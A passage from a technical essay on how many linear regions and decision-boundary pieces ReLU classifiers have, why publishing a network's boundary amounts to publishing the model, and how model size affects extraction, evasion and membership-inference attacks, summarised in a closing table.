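*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of cells grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. A network with one input and L layers of n neurons can have on the order of n^L cells. Four layers of 16 neurons can therefore produce about 65,000 cells, while the same 64 neurons in a single layer produce at most 65.

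A network needs very particular weights to get near that maximum. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), each neuron in a newly initialised network adds a roughly constant number of cells along a line through the input space, so the total along the line is about proportional to the number of neurons, however they are arranged in layers.

But a line is only a tiny part of the input space. The fully connected networks in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments have at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons, so the total number of cells can be enormous even without much depth. If n first-layer neurons have linearly independent weight vectors, which requires at least n inputs, every combination of on and off occurs somewhere, and the first layer alone creates 2ⁿ cells. That is 65,536 cells for 16 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for the 256 neurons in the first layer of the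 CIFAR-10 network.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that when a network has more inputs than neurons, a shallow network can have more cells than a deep one with the same number of neurons. With 784 inputs, one layer of 64 neurons can have 2⁶⁴ cells. Four layers of 16 can't reach that number, because neurons that are off in one layer leave fewer dimensions for the next layer to divide. Where only 8 of the 16 neurons in the first layer are on, for example, the second layer can produce at most 39,203 of its 65,536 on-off combinations.

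#### From cells to boundary pieces

The boundary doesn't have to pass through every cell. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) argues that we may learn little about the boundary from the number of cells, so it counts the boundary's flat pieces instead. Two of its example classifiers have boundaries with 491 and 254 pieces.

With one hidden layer, however, the boundary can pass through almost every cell. The three-input network considered earlier, f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₃) − 1, has eight cells. Its boundary has seven pieces, one in each cell except the one where all three neurons are off, since f is always −1 there. If the third neuron's output weight were −1, f could reach zero only where the first or second neuron was on, so the boundary would have six pieces.

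*The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) gives a general formula for the number of pieces in the decision boundary of such networks, 2ⁿ − 2ᵐ, where n is the number of neurons and m is the number that push f away from zero. With 256 neurons, half pushing f away from zero and half toward it, the boundary would have about 10⁷⁷ pieces.

The formula doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 network, which has four hidden layers and ten classes. But even if its boundary passed through only one in 10²⁴ of the cells its first layer can create, there would still be about 10⁵³ pieces to list.

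#### Grids and samples

Instead of listing pieces, an owner could publish the label at every point of a grid. This works for a classifier with two inputs, such as income and debt, where 1,000 steps on each axis give a million labels. For a classifier with 784 inputs, a grid with only two values per input would have 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, points. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, it would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ points.

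The owner could publish a sample of dual points, but it would be large. For the 400,000 points from the six-layer MNIST network, the directions alone would take up about 5 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number, while the network's weights would fit into 56 kilobytes. The sample would save the attacker fees, but it wouldn't guarantee a complete copy, because it would contain few or no bends from the rarest neurons unless the owner searched for them.

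A large network is therefore by far the shortest exact description of its own boundary. The CIFAR-10 network's 935,370 parameters take up 3.7 megabytes. If the owner publishes them, the attacker doesn't need to group bends or find signs, and the network's size affects only how long it takes to download and run.

### How size affects each kind of copying and attack

The target model's size had little effect on the surrogates in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments. Deeper networks with random weights are much harder to copy by ordinary training, but trained classifiers seem easier to imitate because they follow patterns that are also in the attacker's data.

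Evasion attacks depend more on the number of inputs and the distance to the boundary than on the number of parameters. In their study of membership inference, Li and Zhang varied the amount of training data but not the size of the network. A larger network may memorise more of its training data, which would help the attacker.

The table shows how much model size slows each kind of copying or attack. The last column assumes the owner has published an exact and complete decision boundary, which for a large network means publishing the model.

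| Copy or attack | With queries only | With the boundary published |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a linear classifier | Slightly: queries grow in proportion to the number of features | Hardly at all: the attacker solves one equation per feature |
| Exact copy of a decision tree | Moderately if the service returns scores; severely with labels alone, because queries can grow exponentially with depth | Moderately: no queries, but more boxes take more computing |
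| Recovery of a ReLU network's weights | Severely: more inputs raise the price of each dual point, and the rarest neurons become exponentially harder to find with depth | Moderately if the owner publishes only the pieces, because grouping and numerical error remain; not at all if the owner publishes the model |
| Surrogate with similar behaviour | Slightly: the attacker's data and the target's accuracy matter more | Slightly: labels are free, but the attacker still needs data and computing power; unnecessary if the owner publishes the model |
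| Copy of a smooth, curved boundary from closest counterfactuals | Severely with many features; the number of parameters matters less | Not at all: the attacker no longer needs the explanations |
| Evasion | Moderately with more inputs; no clear effect from more parameters | Slightly: larger models take longer to search offline, and robust ones remain hard to fool |
| Membership inference | Unclear: memorisation matters more, and larger models may memorise more | Unclear: the attacker can measure distances without queries, but the link to memorisation is the same |
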